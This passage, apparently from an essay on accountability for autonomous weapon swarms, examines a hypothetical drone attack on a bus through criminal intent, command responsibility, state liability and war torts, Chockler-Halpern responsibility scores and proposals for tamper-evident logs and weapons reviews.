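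Lowering the standard of intent would help less than it seems. Bo argued in earlier work, summarised by the Asser Institute, a Dutch centre for international law, that even a standard of accepting a known risk would often not be met, because working with autonomous systems changes what people perceive and understand. The operator who saw four confirmations didn't know whether two drones had missed the message or two replies had been lost.

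Courts could also convict the wrong person. Bo (2025), in *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, cites studies of aviation accidents in which pilots kept getting the blame even as automation took over more of the flying. She found no prosecutions yet for war crimes committed with autonomous weapons. If there are any, the operator who watched the screen would be easy to charge, despite having the least influence over how long the permission lasted or what the quorum was.

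Bo was replying to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, who points out that nobody goes to prison when a human soldier honestly mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank. Heller thinks this gap in responsibility matters only if autonomous weapons widen it. Bo agrees that the gap already exists but doesn't accept it as inevitable. She also doubts that anyone can cleanly compare human and machine error rates, because each kind of error causes the other.

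The law requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one, but views differ on when that duty ends. According to Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the International Committee of the Red Cross suggests that the operator must complete this check before launch. Sari argues that the duty applies to the actual person or object attacked, so nobody can fully meet it at launch if the weapon will find its own target. On that view, the commander's check of the road before take-off was necessary but could not settle whether the bus was a lawful target. An inquiry would have to ask whether a shorter permission or a higher quorum had been feasible.

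### Command responsibility

Commanders can be guilty of crimes they did not commit or order. This is called command responsibility, and it generally applies when a superior had effective control over a subordinate, knew or had reason to know of the subordinate's crimes, and failed to prevent or punish them. It seems made for a commander whose drones attack civilians, but Crootof (2016), in *War Torts*, shows that its parts don't fit:

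- The subordinate must have committed a crime. A drone can't, because it has no intent.
- The superior must be able to prevent and punish. Nobody can punish a drone, and nobody could reach the two that were jammed.
- The superior must have had a warning. International judges have asked for information alarming enough to justify further inquiry, and the general fact that a machine may behave unpredictably is probably too vague.

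Spadaro makes a more basic objection in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*. The doctrine assumes a relationship between people, and controlling a subordinate is different from controlling a weapon. Extending the doctrine to drones would treat them as soldiers in order to convict someone else.

Command responsibility still covers the people in a swarm's chain of command. The ordinary doctrine would apply if a staff officer had deliberately switched off the expiry so that the drones could attack the buses, and the commander had known and done nothing.

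The requirement that commanders had a warning may also be easier to meet with swarms. Crootof asks whether one robot's past unlawful act puts commanders on notice about every robot of the same model. It probably should if the drones have identical software and the same quorum, because the next group would behave the same way under the same conditions.

### State responsibility and war torts

A state answers for its forces' violations of the law of armed conflict and must make full reparation, such as by paying compensation. The victims' side doesn't have to identify the officer or drone at fault. State responsibility therefore fits a swarm best, since the drones, the withdrawal and the quorum all belong to the same armed force.

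A state's responsibility is harder to enforce. The International Court of Justice can hear a case between states only if both have accepted its authority. In 2016, only 72 of the 193 UN members had accepted it in general, and China, France, Russia and the United States were not among them. After the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, Iran sued the United States in the court. The United States disputed the court's jurisdiction and in 1996 agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families, but never admitted fault.

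Crootof concludes from such cases that states may object less to paying than to accepting moral blame. She proposes a category of "war torts", serious violations of the law of armed conflict for which the state must pay, whether or not any individual is guilty. The model is the domestic law that makes people pay for injuries they cause without treating them as criminals. She would make liability for autonomous weapons strict, so victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness. An armed force could then reduce its costs by making the weapons safer or using them less often.

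Under the 2016 proposal, a state could still argue that the attack on the bus was an honest mistake and broke no law. Crootof (2022), in *War Torts*, widened the scheme to cover lawful acts that harm civilians, which would remove this defence. A special tribunal could hear claims, and independent representatives could sue on behalf of victims who lacked the means to do so or whose governments preferred not to.

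The United States voluntarily paid about $32 million to civilians in Afghanistan and Iraq between 2001 and early 2007, so such payments are not unusual. But a government that chooses when to pay may be much less willing to let a tribunal decide. A rich state could also treat compensation as a running cost and leave the quorum at two. Human Rights Watch (2015) argues for personal accountability because punishment deters others and gives victims the satisfaction of seeing a guilty party condemned. Neither compensation nor a trial of the wrong officer would achieve that. The most sensible arrangement would reserve criminal trials for people who acted wilfully and make the state pay in every case.

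### What a swarm adds

Many people contribute to an ordinary air strike too. Bo quotes the legal scholar Oona Hathaway and the journalist Azmat Khan, who describe how everyone involved can feel innocent: the analyst thinks the commander demanded an unrealistic estimate, the commander thinks the information was good, and each blames a flaw somewhere else. A swarm involves even more people, because its limits may come from a mapmaker, a staff officer, a manufacturer and a government, some of whom wrote their part years earlier.

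In the Lieber Institute article on Ukraine, Oktenli discusses four reasons that Vincent Boulanin, a weapons researcher in Stockholm, gives for why accountability is hard: the law is unsettled, some software is unpredictable, many people are involved, and commanders can't easily foresee what a system will do. Oktenli sees only the last as partly an engineering problem, so better hardware can't solve the rest.

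Updates that reach only some members make the problem worse. At 14:01 the six drones were not all operating under the same rules. A court trying to establish whether the swarm had permission to attack would find that the records of four drones conflicted with those of the other two. A soldier who missed an order might still see families boarding a bus and wonder whether to fire, but the drones had no equivalent of that doubt.

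A swarm can also cause harm that no drone would have caused alone. Suppose two drones each hit a different wall of a warehouse. Either strike alone would have left the building standing, but together they bring it down on twenty people sheltering in the basement. A prosecutor who assessed each strike separately might find both proportionate. To find the crime, if there is one, the prosecutor would have to assess the strikes as a single attack. The natural person to question is whoever decided how many strikes the group could make on one building.

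### Measuring each contribution

Asking whether an attack would have happened without a particular drone isn't enough. If five drones confirm a target and only three confirmations are needed, the attack would have gone ahead without any one of them, which seems to mean that none of them caused it. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, two computer scientists, solve this with a degree of responsibility:

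degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (1 + k)

Here k is the smallest number of other things that would have had to change to make this contribution decisive. In an election won 6–5, each winning vote is already decisive, so k is 0 and the score is 1. In an election won 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one of the remaining votes became decisive, so k is 5 and each vote scores 1/6.

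With five drones and a quorum of three, if exactly three confirm, each of those three scores 1. If all five confirm, each scores 1/3, because two others would have to hold back before its confirmation became necessary. The person who chose the quorum can be scored the same way, assuming they could have required as many as five confirmations.

| Confirmations given | Score of each confirming drone | Score of the person who chose a quorum of three |
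|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 5 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

If four drones confirmed, requiring all five to confirm would have stopped the attack, so the person is still decisive even though no single drone was. If all five confirmed, one drone would also have had to hold back, so the person scores 1/2. If fifty drones confirmed under the same quorum of three, each drone would score only 1/48, while a person who could have required all fifty would still score 1/2. If the person could have required approval from a human who would have refused, the person scores 1 in every case.

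Redundancy lowers each machine's score because it makes the machine easier to replace. Chockler and Halpern point out that engineers want low scores, since a system tolerates faults better when no part has a high one. But investigators find fewer decisive machines in a more reliable swarm, which gives them more reason to look at the people who designed it.

The scores also depend on what the investigator treats as changeable. The drones' scores in the table are for a fixed quorum. If the quorum could change too, raising it to five would be the only change needed to make each of the five confirming drones decisive, and their scores would rise from 1/3 to 1/2. Two expert witnesses could therefore give a court different scores from the same records.

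In the bus case, exactly two drones confirmed and the quorum was two, so each scores 1. If worse jamming had caused all six to miss the withdrawal and confirm, each would have scored only 1/5, even though the group's failure would have been bigger.

Most of the people score 1 as well. With a quorum of three, the two isolated drones could not have attacked. A 60-second permission would have lapsed half a minute before the attack. Better recognition software would have prevented the attack on the bus. The bus driver also scores 1, because he or she would have avoided the drones by taking another road. Nobody should blame the driver, so cause and blame have to be assessed separately.

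The scores don't add up to 1 either, so they can't be used to divide a compensation bill. The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, can. It averages the difference each contributor makes over every order in which the contributors could have joined. Five identical confirming drones would each get 1/5, and three drones that were all needed would each get 1/3.

### From cause to blame

Chockler and Halpern define blame by what a person believed before acting:

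degree of blame = sum over possible situations of (probability of the situation × degree of responsibility in it)

In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one has live bullets and nobody knows which one. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

Suppose tests had shown that a 120-second permission would cause a wrongful attack on 1 flight in 50, and that a shorter one would have prevented each of those attacks. The staff officer's degree of blame for choosing 120 seconds would be 0.02 × 1 = 0.02. An officer who had never seen the results, and thought such an attack impossible, would have a degree of blame of 0. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor who didn't know that a drug was dangerous for some patients, and note that a court may ask what the doctor should have known. By that standard, an officer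 who should have known the test results would also have a degree of blame of 0.02.

A score of 0.02 is a small risk for one flight, but the officer chose the setting for every flight. If the flights are independent, the chance of at least one such attack over 100 flights is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. A court would reach very different conclusions about what the officer knew depending on whether it looked at one flight or the whole campaign.

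Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that the formula leaves out intentions and available alternatives, and moral judgement needs both. If a 60-second permission would have lapsed so often that troops under fire lost their support, choosing 120 seconds may have been reasonable.

*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) brings the theory closer to ordinary judgement by considering what is normal or typical, which affects what people regard as a cause. Jamming is normal in war, so if every other unit used a quorum of four, investigators would probably look harder at this unit's quorum. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reports an experiment by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which groups played a game of counting triangles. A version of Chockler and Halpern's model predicted how much responsibility people assigned to each player better than two rival models, including one based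 only on how far off each player's count was. The result does not establish how people should judge groups, but it suggests that people may feel less responsible as more colleagues and machines duplicate their part.

### Would better records help?

The most common remedy is a log that nobody can secretly alter. One way to build it is to store a mathematical fingerprint of each entry in the next, so that if someone changes an old entry, it no longer matches its fingerprint. Oktenli wants the record to show when the sensors disagreed, what probability the system assigned to its identification and what drove it, when each step happened, and whether the identification switched back and forth.

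In the bus case, such a log could show that two drones still carried the old permission at 14:01:30 and how confidently they had identified a truck. The attacking drone was destroyed, so investigators would need the other drone or a copy sent before the link failed. Sharing the log wouldn't solve this problem. The robots in *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* use a blockchain, a ledger that many machines share, but two isolated drones can't add to such a ledger until they reconnect.

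Oktenli considers such records necessary but not sufficient. They can't show whether the sensor reports were true, so they won't expose the slow deception he warns about. He would add a separate duty to protect the input data. Access is also difficult, because the armed force under investigation normally holds the log and can keep it secret.

His other main proposal is that the Article 36 weapons review should cover the composition rule, here the quorum of two. Before the swarm flies, the reviewer should be able to say where a human makes a judgement in each mode of operation. The commander's legal adviser should understand this too, because a court will ask who decided and on what basis.

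This would probably have done more to protect the bus passengers than any log. A reviewer who asked what happens when jamming isolates two drones would have seen that those two could still attack while the other four were refusing. Requiring four of the six drones to agree would have prevented the attack, since no isolated minority could reach that quorum, though the group would have missed more real targets. The review would have limits, because the state that wants the weapon would conduct it and could examine only the situations that someone thought of.

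Naming an author for every limit, as Carey proposes for the cells of a map, would help investigators find the people who chose it. It might also make those people more careful. But recording only a name could produce the same unfairness that Bo describes in aviation. If a captain typed in "120" because a general had rejected 60, the record should also include the general's name, the reason and the alternatives on offer. Default settings need authors too, because a quorum of two may have come with the product and never been changed by anyone in the armed force.

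### Who answers for the bus?

An inquiry with good records might reach the following results. No court has decided such a case, so the last column is a judgement about how the law would probably apply.

| Who | Causal score | What matters for blame | Probable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander | 1, for launching the drones | Withdrew the permission as soon as the buses were reported | No war crime, unless the launch itself was reckless |
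| Staff officer | 1, for the 120 seconds | Had seen, or should have seen, the test results | Discipline; possibly a charge of recklessness, but not at the ICC |
| Manufacturer | 1, for the quorum | Whether it told the buyer what two isolated drones could do | No war crime; perhaps a claim by the buyer |
| Contractor | 1, for the recognition software | Whether its tests included buses | The same |
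| Operator | 1 if a second message would have got through, otherwise 0 | Could not tell a missed order from a lost reply | Probably nothing, but at risk of becoming the scapegoat |
| State | Not scored | Sent the drones and controlled the rules | Compensation if the attack was unlawful; in every case under war torts |

So it is quite possible that nobody would go to prison for the eleven deaths, even though an inquiry could fairly criticise several people's choices. The state can still pay compensation, and the people who set the limits can still explain and change them, so responsibility as a whole remains despite the gap in criminal punishment.

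Recklessness would be much easier to prove if the group attacked a second bus. The commander would know from the first attack that a withdrawal can fail to reach two drones and that two are enough to attack. Anyone who then sent the group out near civilians again with the same quorum and the same 120 seconds would be doing so despite that warning.
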